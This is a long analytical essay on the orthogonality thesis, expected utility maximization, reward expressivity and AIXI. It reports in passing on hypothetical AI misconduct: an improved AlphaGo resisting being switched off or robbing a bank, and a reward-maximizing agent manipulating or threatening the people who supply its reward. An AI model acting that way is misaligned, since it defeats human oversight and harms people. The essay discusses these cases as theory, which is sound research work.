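No row follows from the one above it. Bostrom says in a footnote that he is claiming logical possibility, and that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. Armstrong wrote in an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* that if humans can build human-level AIs, "we can build them with any goal". In the published version he changed this to an extremely broad spectrum of goals, and added that his results do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build, though they make it more likely.

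According to *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers most often go wrong on the last row. The post includes a small poll on what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. The wording may have misled some of them, and a reworded poll gave a different result. But the post is right that showing a combination is possible reveals almost nothing about how common it will be. For example, nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with human life, and this alone could produce a strong correlation between intelligence and goals. Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to build than human-like ones also implies that some goals are more likely than others.

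The any-goal objection is only about what can exist, so it doesn't depend on the last row, or even on the claim that an AI could be built with any goal. One AI with a suitable goal would be enough, provided that having the goal made it a maximizer.

Which pairings of intelligence and goal are possible also depends on the environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes the thesis that nearly every pairing is possible in every environment from the thesis that each pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper's counterexamples affect only the first thesis, and the second is enough for the objection.

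### Can a general intelligence leave its goals alone?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for thinking AI could destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. The claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control is about general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

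Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Those who fear such a machine suppose that it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Yet they also suppose that it would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

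Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, so they do not refute step 2. But if an agent needs general intelligence to operate across the range of situations a person faces, and general intelligence involves reflecting on goals, then the soldier-like machine they allow would not show that the sceptics about maximizers are wrong.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung replies that being able to reconsider a goal is different from having a motive to change it. An AI whose only final goal is paperclips can foresee that giving up this goal would probably mean fewer paperclips, so by its own standards it has no reason to do so, except in special circumstances.

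People do seem to revise their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations. The first is that our real final goals are basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. But then humans all have much the same final goals, which makes this defence awkward for anyone who also accepts step 1. The second is that AI differs from us because training sets its goals by a process independent of its reasoning. This explanation depends on whether training really instils the goal it rewards.

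Dung also assumes an agent that judges every decision, including a decision about its goals, by the goals it already has. This describes a maximizer well. The reply shows that a paperclip maximizer would have little reason to change its goal, but not that a generally intelligent system must decide this way.

### Moral insight and moral motivation

Some philosophers think that intelligence leads to good goals. Dung discusses Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton cites evidence about psychopaths' cognitive deficits. If he is right, an AI that learned one well might tend to learn the other. His argument is about what to expect by default, and he does not claim that a superintelligence must be moral. Dung answers that even a perfect grasp of ethics would not make an AI care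 about it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström has set out an argument for the stronger conclusion. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without some motivation to do it. Then a superintelligence would have some motivation to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgment and motivation, which philosophers call internalism.

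Dung responds by clarifying what internalists mean. They know that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and be completely unmoved by it. They say that such a person does not make genuine moral judgments, perhaps because the person uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them, but they do not predict that the professor will behave better. On this view, a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would likewise not have sincerely judged killing to be wrong. "This is not comforting," Dung writes. Redefining intelligence to exclude such a machine would not help either, since its power to act would be the same.

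According to Dung, a successful objection would have to show that an agent needs certain goals to have or acquire certain abilities. He leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward. Current methods already have limits, and a system learns poorly if it receives rewards too rarely.

### Goals that shift as understanding grows

The researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed an "obliqueness thesis", which lies between orthogonality and convergence. On her view, an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but agents do not all arrive at the same values. An agent does not divide neatly into beliefs that improve and goals that stay fixed, partly because it has to express its goals in concepts that change as it learns.

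Suppose an AI learns to value paperclips while it thinks of the world in terms of ordinary objects, and later masters atomic physics and computer simulation. Its old preferences may not determine whether a paperclip still counts if it is a few atoms across or exists only in a simulation, and two equally faithful ways of extending them could lead it to do very different things. A maximizer needs a utility function that still applies in new situations, and here it is unclear what value the old function would assign to the new outcomes. A designer could supply a rule for translating old concepts into new ones, but Taylor finds the known proposals unsatisfactory.

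This counts against Arbital's strong form, since some goals would fit a given level of understanding more naturally than others. It does not rule out the weak form, because an agent could extend its idea of a paperclip in some arbitrary way and then pursue the result with great skill.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to large language models. These models absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing, and the values help them focus on what is relevant. Heylighen argues that without values, any intelligence would face more possibilities than it could search. But an agent that wants paperclips can also judge relevance, by whether something affects the number of paperclips. Heylighen also holds that language models take their goals from users' prompts. If one model can serve thousands of users with different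 aims, it looks more like an example of orthogonality than an exception to it.

### Selection for some goals over others

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published in April 2026, goes further than Taylor. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality. It argues instead about which agents would survive if AIs competed and improved themselves. A paperclip maximizer has to keep translating its goal into each new understanding of physics and resist changes that would make it more adaptable. A rival that values intelligence and keeping its options open for their own sake has to do neither, so over time it should win.

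The standard reply is that a paperclip maximizer can do research and gather resources while they are useful, without valuing them for their own sake. The essay's author accepts this, but doubts that such an agent would hold up under repeated self-modification and competition as well as one that does value them. The author doesn't estimate how much an agent would be held back by having to translate its goal into these pursuits. This matters because if the disadvantage is small, a paperclip maximizer with a slight head start could still win. One commenter doubted that selection favours intelligence, since ants are very successful and a world of programs that are easy to run and quick to copy might favour swarms of simple ones.

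The author considers the strongest objection to be that an AI with a crude goal might defeat all its rivals before selection had time to work. The author replies that holding on to power would still be hard and reward intelligence, because the victor would have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee. This gives the victor a reason to stay intelligent, but its goal could still be to make paperclips.

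Even if the essay is right, its conclusion would only slightly weaken the case that expected utility maximizers can exist. Wanting ever more intelligence is also a goal, and nothing in the selection argument rules out an agent that maximizes it. If competition drove every successful AI towards that goal, most other goals would disappear, but some of the surviving AIs could still be expected utility maximizers.

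## Whether having a goal makes an agent an expected utility maximizer

An agent can have a goal, and be very good at achieving it, while choosing between risky options in a way that no utility function fits. So having a goal isn't enough to make an agent an expected utility maximizer, contrary to step 3 of the any-goal objection, which would count any AI that wants only paperclips as one. The step comes easily to people who work on AI because the AI literature often uses "utility function" and "goal" interchangeably, as Naudé notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023).

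### The direction of the inference

A designer could build an AI with a planner that calculates expected utilities and a separate file that holds the utility function. The designer could then change what the AI wants by replacing the file, without changing the planner. Armstrong points out that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of such a design. He calls its utility function prescriptive, because programmers put it there and it determines the AI's choices. A descriptive utility function only summarizes preferences that an agent has for other reasons.

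So if an AI is a maximizer with a replaceable utility function, it can have any goal. Step 3 needs the reverse, that an AI which can have any goal must be a maximizer, and this doesn't follow. For example, a taxi driver who will go to any address may still take a long route to each one.

Armstrong does not rely on the reverse inference. He observes that neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no clear and separate utility function, so he sets utility-based designs aside and argues for the thesis in what he considers the harder cases. He uses saints, hostages and serial killers as examples of agents with unusual goals, but does not present any of them as maximizers. Anyone who relies on Armstrong for step 2 still needs other support for step 3.

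### The Allais choices

Humans are the obvious test, because everyone agrees that they have goals. In the pair of choices that Allais devised, the first is between these options:

- A: 1 million for sure.
- B: an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between these:

- C: an 11% chance of 1 million, and otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 5 million, and otherwise nothing.

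Many people choose A and D. They don't want to risk a guaranteed fortune, but when they will probably get nothing either way, they would rather try for the larger prize.

To see why no utility function over amounts of money fits both choices, set u(nothing) = 0. Choosing A over B then requires

u(1 million) > 0.89 u(1 million) + 0.10 u(5 million),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1 million) from both sides gives

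0.11 u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million).

Choosing D over C requires

0.10 u(5 million) > 0.11 u(1 million).

These two choices contradict each other. The first implies that, to the person, 5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much as 1 million, and the second implies that it is worth more.

A lottery with 100 numbered tickets shows where the independence axiom comes in:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
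|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, the first 89 tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Under independence, the choice shouldn't depend on what the options have in common, so someone who takes A over B should also take C over D.

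Counting regret as part of the outcome would remove the contradiction, but the revised utility function would have to fit the person's choices in other gambles where regret is possible.

Nor can random mistakes explain the pattern. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a common model of imperfect choice, in which

P(option) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the option),

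and a larger β means that the person picks the better option more reliably. Whatever the utility function, the gap in expected utility between A and B is exactly the same as the gap between C and D. The model therefore predicts that a person will choose A over B just as often as C over D. People who favour A and D depart from it in a consistent direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list other systematic departures, such as choosing differently when someone describes the same options in another way.

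People who choose A and D still want money and may be very good at making it. They have a goal, but their choices do not maximize the expected value of any utility function over money.

### How consistent people are

The Allais choices involve imaginary fortunes, but *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tested how people choose when they are paid real money. The study gave 1,182 adults in the Netherlands 25 decisions each. In each decision, the participant divided points between two accounts by clicking on a line on a screen. The slope of the line determined how many points in one account the participant had to give up to get one more in the other. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely. At the end, a computer picked one decision at random, and the participant received a quarter of a euro for each point in the account that paid out.

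The researchers tested whether each person's choices fitted any utility function over pairs of amounts. For example, suppose one line allows up to 100 points in the first account or up to 50 in the second, and a participant chooses 20 and 40. On another line the limits are swapped, and they choose 40 and 20. On the first line they could have had 50 and 25, which is more points in both accounts than 40 and 20. On the second they could have had 25 and 50, which is more in both than 20 and 40. If more points are better, the participant has ranked each choice above the other.

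The consistency score measures how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove such contradictions. In this example, the pair the participant rejected costs only 80% of the budget each time, so the score is 0.80. The average score in the experiment was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954. The score also seems to be related to how people make decisions outside the experiment, since households whose main financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics.

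This is a much weaker test than expected utility. Someone who always put every point in the first account would get a perfect score, even though this often means buying the more expensive points for no reason. The accounts were equally likely to pay out, so swapping the two amounts should not change how good a choice is. When Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of each decision to the data, the average score fell to 0.733.

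In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) tested expected utility theory itself, assuming that people dislike risk, on the Dutch data and two similar surveys of American adults. Only 5 of the 3,724 participants fitted the theory exactly. Many participants with perfect consistency scores were still far from maximizing expected utility.

An exact fit over 25 decisions is a demanding test, so Echenique and colleagues also calculated how badly participants would have to misread the prices for their choices to be consistent with expected utility. For the median Dutch participant, the largest misreading would have to be by a factor of about 3.7. The researchers then tested how many participants would need implausibly large misreadings. Even on the assumptions least favourable to the participants, they could reject expected utility for at most 30% of the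 Dutch sample, and for at most 11% and 21% of the two American samples.

That result is consistent with the view that most people try to maximize expected utility but make mistakes. But their mistaken beliefs can differ from one decision to the next. If a utility function needs a new mistaken belief to explain each of 25 decisions, the function and those beliefs together are not much shorter than a list of the decisions, so the function doesn't make the person a maximizer in the sense defined earlier.

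A defender of step 3 can also separate the goal from the behaviour. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) responds to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing how people express a goal from how they behave in pursuing it. Perhaps each of us has a utility function and fails to maximize it. But such an agent has a goal without being a maximizer, which step 3 rules out.

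The evidence for step 1 therefore comes from agents that are counterexamples to step 3. Armstrong's copied minds don't avoid this problem, because a copy of someone who chooses A and D would choose them too.

### Pursuing a goal without maximizing

Some departures from maximization are not mistakes. The economist Herbert Simon held that people often satisfice, meaning that they look for a good enough option and stop when they find one. Someone looking for a flat might take the first one that is near a station and costs less than 1,000 a month. If two such flats came up one after the other, identical except that the second was cheaper, this person would take the first, but they would take the second if offered both at once. No fixed ranking of flats predicts both choices. A maximizer may also stop early if viewing flats is tiring enough, but a satisficer doesn't have to work out whether stopping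 early is the best choice.

An agent can also refuse to do certain things whatever they would achieve. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes building AI systems with such absolute constraints. These differ from very large finite penalties, which a big enough benefit would outweigh. An infinite penalty would rule out too much, because an agent with an infinite aversion to killing could never take the small risk of killing someone by driving to the supermarket.

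Barrington's solution is to score each act by how far it is likely to violate a duty, and to round the score so that small risks round to zero. The agent first compares the rounded scores and uses expected value only to break ties.

His example is Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is the one that will fire, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but if he doesn't pull it, many other people die. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens Amber, and not pulling it has no effect.

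Ronnie doesn't know whether the gun will fire. If he knew that it would, he would not pull the trigger, because no number of deaths prevented could justify certain killing. If he knew that it would not, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But if a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, the tie-break applies, and Ronnie should pull the trigger if enough other lives are at stake.

An expected utility maximizer could not choose like this. If not pulling has higher utility whether or not the gun would fire, then it has higher expected utility whatever the probabilities are. Ronnie still has aims, and he pursues them by a rule that someone could program. One design Barrington suggests combines an ordinary reward-maximizing module with a second module that vetoes any act whose risk is unacceptable, so the system as a whole need not be an expected utility maximizer.

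### Goals that a reward cannot express

Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by giving them numerical rewards, has its own version of step 3. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of a reward signal. If that were true, every goal would correspond to a particularly simple kind of utility function that adds up rewards from moment to moment.

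If the goal is to behave in one particular way, the hypothesis is trivially true as long as the right action depends only on the current situation. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward function that works, which assigns +1 to each action that matches the desired behaviour and −1 to each that doesn't. This is much like the utility function that made the twitching robot a perfect maximizer. The hypothesis has problems when more than one behaviour is acceptable.

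*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. It proves that there are tasks that no such reward can express. One is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Another has the same structure as the following household example.

A robot cleans one room on Monday and one on Tuesday. Its owner wants it to clean the kitchen on one day and the hall on the other, in either order. Let k₁ and h₁ be the rewards for cleaning the kitchen and the hall on Monday, and k₂ and h₂ the rewards on Tuesday. Both acceptable plans must earn the highest possible total, M:

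k₁ + h₂ = M and h₁ + k₂ = M.

Adding these and regrouping the terms gives

(k₁ + k₂) + (h₁ + h₂) = 2M.

Neither bracket can be more than M, so both must equal M. A robot that cleans the kitchen twice therefore earns as much as one that does what its owner wants.

Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small simulated environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks could not be expressed, and the proportion of inexpressible tasks grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike.

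If the robot remembers which room it cleaned on Monday, its reward can depend on that memory, which solves the cleaning problem. Memory also solves the problem of keeping a promise, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention as something that simple rewards cannot easily express. A utility function over whole histories can express both goals. These examples show that not every goal can be expressed as a simple reward, but they leave open whether every goal can be expressed as a utility function.

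A result from Bowling and colleagues bears more directly on step 3. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, and prove that a simple reward can express it if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The fifth, which concerns time, requires that putting the same event before two histories either leaves the strength of the preference between them unchanged or shrinks it by a factor that depends only on that event.

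Some ordinary goals violate the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximize one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. A simpler example is a courier firm that wants to make as many deliveries as possible, provided that it expects no more than one parking fine a week.

| Plan | Expected deliveries | Expected fines | With a 50% chance of snow |
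|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 1 | 50 deliveries, 0.5 fines |
| Rushed | 200 | 2 | 100 deliveries, 1 fine |

In normal weather the firm chooses the careful plan, because the rushed one exceeds the limit. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that snow will close the roads, which would mean no deliveries and no fines under either plan. This brings the rushed plan within the limit, so the firm chooses it. The chance of snow is the same for both plans but reverses the firm's preference, which violates independence. Remembering more of the past would not help, because the violation comes from how the firm compares risks.

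*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines further cases, including tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a reward can encode only goals under which the agent can compare all its options, as the completeness axiom also requires.

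Someone could reply that the courier firm's aim is not a proper goal, because proper goals obey the axioms. That would make step 3 true of the agent's preferences by definition, but it would weaken steps 1 and 2, which would also have to be about goals that obey the axioms. A list of saints, accountants and serial killers does not show that anyone has such a goal.

### A planner with a replaceable utility table

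Building a maximizer is a better way to argue for the objection's conclusion. Suppose a program controls a small workshop with three machines and can run one of them each day, producing a box of clips, a box of pins or nothing. The program stores the probability of each result for each machine, and the utility of each result. Every morning, for each machine, it multiplies each result's probability by its utility and adds up the products. It then runs the machine with the highest total.

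Here are two tables its owner might install:

- The clip table gives clips 1, pins 0 and nothing 0.
- The pin table gives clips 0.9, pins 1 and nothing 0.

| Machine | Clips | Pins | Nothing | Score with clip table | Score with pin table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip machine | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Pin machine | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Combined machine | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.95 |

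The owner changes the program's goal by swapping the table, without changing the planner. The program runs the clip machine when it has the clip table. With the pin table, it runs the combined machine, because pins score only slightly higher than clips in that table and the combined machine always produces something.

This program is a real expected utility maximizer, and a procedural one. Its owner listed the outcomes before it made any choices, and three numbers are enough to describe its goal. We can use the same numbers to predict its choices in new conditions. If wear reduces the clip machine's success rate to 40%, the program with the clip table will switch to the combined machine, which scores 0.50 to the clip machine's 0.40.

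The program is a maximizer because of how it chooses, not because it has a goal. If it instead went down the list and ran the first machine that scored at least 0.7, it would still run the clip machine with the clip table. With the pin table, it would also run the clip machine, even though that machine scores lowest of the three on that table. If the list were reversed, it would run the combined machine instead. The owner could still install any table, and the program would still use it to avoid results that aren't good enough, but it would no longer maximize.

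### Goal-completeness

Liron Shapira, who writes about the risks of AI, expects capable AI systems in general to end up with replaceable goals. Shapira calls an AI "goal-complete" if it can take any goal as input and act to effectively steer the future towards it.

Shapira argues by analogy with computers. The arcade game Breakout, released in 1976, ran on circuits that could do nothing else. Manufacturers later found it easier to use general-purpose chips and vary the software between products, and today even an electric toothbrush may contain such a chip. A general-purpose computer can carry out any other computer's calculation, given enough time and memory. Shapira expects AI to converge in the same way on systems that can pursue any other AI's goal, and sees language models' ability to handle a wide variety of written requests as a step towards this.

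One objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no search method does better than trying things at random when averaged over every possible goal. But nearly all of those goals are arbitrary arrangements of matter that nobody would ask for. An AI could do no better than chance on average and still be excellent at achieving every goal a person could describe.

A more serious difficulty is what "effectively" means. A computer either can or can't carry out a calculation, whereas steering the future is a matter of degree. A machine that tried random actions until one worked would also accept any goal. Shapira grants that very slow or weak steering is a degenerate case, so goal-completeness needs some standard of effectiveness. But that standard can't be maximization, because Shapira counts humans as goal-complete since they can think of useful steps towards a very wide range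 of goals. People who choose A and D don't maximize expected utility, so if they can be goal-complete, an AI can be goal-complete without maximizing it either.

The analogy does make it more plausible that developers could separate an AI's goal from its ability to plan. An AI with that structure would resemble the workshop program, and whether it was a maximizer would depend on whether its planner always picked the best action.

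### From the workshop to the world

This shows that the objection is right about small, closed problems. If a designer can list the actions, outcomes and probabilities, and the machine has time to score every action, then a maximizer can exist for every utility table over those outcomes. The sceptic's strongest claim, that no real agent could maximize expected utility, is false for agents that only ever face a problem like this.

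Naudé argues that relying on expected utility theory confines AI to such "small worlds". A general agent would have to deal with outcomes that nobody had listed, such as Taylor's simulated paperclips. It would need probabilities for events unlike any it had seen, and it would face far more possible plans than it could score one by one.

These obstacles depend little on whether the agent wants clips, pins or human happiness, so replacing the utility table won't fix a planner that misses the best action. A general maximizer would need a planner that could overcome them, and the variety of possible goals is no reason to think that anyone could build such a planner.

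## AIXI and the limits on a fully general maximizer

Such a planner exists in theory. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes expected reward in any computable environment, meaning any world a computer program could simulate. AIXI needs no list of outcomes or table of probabilities. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about the world and learns from experience which ones to discard. Its planner is separate from the reward, as in the workshop, so Armstrong's remark that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true of such designs applies to AIXI too. But nobody can build AIXI, and some of the reasons would apply to any fully general maximizer.

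### The formula

AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. The last cycle is m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over. The last sum covers only the programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

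- Each q is a program that could be the world. U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Given the agent's actions, it runs q and prints observations and rewards. Programs whose output contradicts what AIXI has already seen drop out of the sum, which is how AIXI learns.
- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple worlds count for much more than complicated ones.
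- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the last cycle.
- The sums and maximums alternate. Each sum averages over what the world might do next, and each maximum then picks the best action in light of what the world did.

For example, suppose AIXI can press a left or a right button, and only two programs still fit its experience. In both, the left button gives a reward of 0.6 per press. The right button gives no reward in the shorter program and a reward of 1 in the other, which is one bit longer. The shorter program has twice the weight, so its probability is 2/3. With one press remaining, the left button is better, because the right button's expected reward is 1/3.

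With ten presses remaining, pressing left every time earns 6. Pressing right once reveals which program is true. If the button pays, AIXI keeps pressing it and earns 10. If it doesn't, AIXI switches to the left button and earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The expected total is

1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 5.4 = 6.93,

so AIXI tries the right button first. It explores only because the information is worth more than it costs.

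The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average. Other agents can do better in particular worlds, but none has a higher expected reward when we average over all computable worlds using these weights.

### Why no computer can run it

AIXI has to consider infinitely many programs. Some run forever without printing the next observation, and no general method can identify all of these. Therefore, no computer can work out the exact weights.

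For some uncomputable quantities, a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has done so. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that an ideal agent should meet at least this standard, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. They prove that AIXI with an infinite lifetime, as Hutter first defined it, does not meet it. Part of the reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, and it is hard to establish that they are tied. With a revised definition of long-run value, a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin of the best does meet the standard.

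Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes, considers only programs for choosing actions that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per cycle. It works as follows:

1. It goes through every string of a certain length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own expected reward.
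2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will lead to.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent a program from winning with an inflated estimate. AIXItl does at least as well, by this measure, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. A program that chooses well but has no such proof might still beat it.

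Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, there are roughly 10³⁰ programs. To choose one action, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years, even if it ran each program for only a single step. Checking the proofs beforehand would typically take far longer, since a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

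### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's weights depend on the choice of universal machine. This matters little for pure prediction, where a change of machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no similar guarantee, because an agent that acts may never gather the evidence that would correct its first assumptions.

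Their construction starts with any computable way of behaving, such as always pressing the left button. They then design a universal machine that gives a large weight to a particular world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but if the agent ever does anything else, it gets no reward from then on.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and AIXI gives this world a probability of 99%. Pressing right then has an expected value of at most 0.01 on the same scale, even if it would earn the maximum reward under every other hypothesis. AIXI will press left as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It will also never discover its mistake, because always pressing left produces the same observations whether or not the threat is real.

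It follows that for any behaviour, there is a universal machine on which AIXI with a finite lifetime would behave that way. If we score agents by one machine's weights, an AIXI that uses another machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, not an absolute one.

This resembles the twitching robot example, except that the beliefs, rather than the utility function, are chosen to fit the behaviour. It also fails the conditions set out earlier, because the specially designed machine contains a description of the behaviour.

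Most people would reject such a machine as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Making AIXI explore more would weaken the influence of its initial weights, but the known agent that does this takes exploratory actions even when it expects them to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

An AIXI that presses the left button forever is still maximizing expected utility, given its beliefs. Leike and Hutter's result therefore shows that a general maximizer can be incompetent, not that general maximizers are impossible.

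### Utilities without an upper limit

A different problem arises if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose an agent has an infinite list of hypotheses, where hypothesis k has a probability of 2^(−k) and leads to an outcome with a utility of 4^k. The expected utility is

½ × 4 + ¼ × 16 + ⅛ × 64 + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …,

which is infinite. If every action has an infinite expected utility, the agent has no basis for choosing between them. If the even-numbered hypotheses lead to equally large losses instead, the running total goes 2, −2, 6, −10 and never settles, so the expected utility is undefined.

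In this example, the sum would be finite if the probabilities shrank faster, such as in proportion to 8^(−k). *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that an agent can't avoid the problem this way if it gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a computable lower limit on how small that probability can be. The theorem also assumes that utility has no upper limit and that a program can find experiences that guarantee more than any given amount of it. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

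The proof relies on the enormous numbers that short programs can print. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. B(n) exceeds every computable function of n infinitely often. For each B(n), de Blanc constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then provides at least that much utility, whatever the agent does.

The probabilities of these environments can shrink only at a computable rate, which isn't fast enough to offset the utilities. Probability times utility is at least 1 infinitely often, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't be finite. The same argument works for 2^(−k), 8^(−k) or any other computable rule. Gathering more evidence doesn't help, because de Blanc can construct new environments that match it.

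### What a limit on utility does to "any goal"

The usual reply is to limit utility. In their work on computability, Leike and Hutter assume each reward lies between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less, so the total is finite. With finitely many possible actions and observations, every environment they consider then has an optimal policy.

This rules out some utility functions that people have in mind when they talk about paperclip maximizers. If n is the number of paperclips, the obvious choice is u(n) = n, which has no limit. A limited alternative is

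u(n) = n / (n + 1,000,000).

More paperclips are still always better, but utility never reaches 1. The two functions give the same ranking of guaranteed outcomes but rank some gambles differently. With the limited function, a million paperclips have a utility of 0.5, so the agent would keep them rather than accept a 49% chance of any larger number. With u(n) = n, it would give them up for a 49% chance of three million.

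So an agent can maximize a utility function that always favours more paperclips, but it can't value every additional paperclip equally if it also gives weight to every computable world. A limit on how many paperclips the universe can hold would bound the agent's utility only if the agent were certain of that limit, and an agent with that certainty would no longer give weight to every computable world.

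AIXI also restricts the range of goals because it maximizes the reward it receives, not some feature of the world. If we rewarded it for making paperclips, it would maximize the reward and not the number of paperclips. Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who provide the reward. De Blanc's utility function likewise depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perception of their friends and not about the friends themselves.

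The any-goal objection can hold under both restrictions, because it needs only one goal for which a maximizer could exist. But AIXI does not support the claim that a general maximizer could exist for every goal.

### Agents inside the world

AIXI is also outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei, who is like AIXI, is playing a video game. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, he affects the game only through the controller, and nothing in the game can affect his brain. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is a physical part of the world she wants to change, as all real agents are.

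Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store even one complete description of it. AIXI learns by ruling out wrong descriptions, but Emmy can't find the right one that way if it was never among her hypotheses.

A real agent affects the world through more than its chosen actions. Its computer uses power, gives off heat and takes time to calculate, and other agents might inspect it or run copies of it. AIXI's formula accounts for the consequences of its actions but not for those of the calculation that selects them.

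Emmy is made of ordinary physical parts, so the world can damage or change her. She might also accidentally change her own goals while trying to improve herself, or create a part of herself that pursues a different goal. Hutter illustrates the danger with a robot that starts out knowing nothing. It may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, before it can learn that it should have recharged. Hutter concludes that such a robot would need some built-in survival skills, as animals do.

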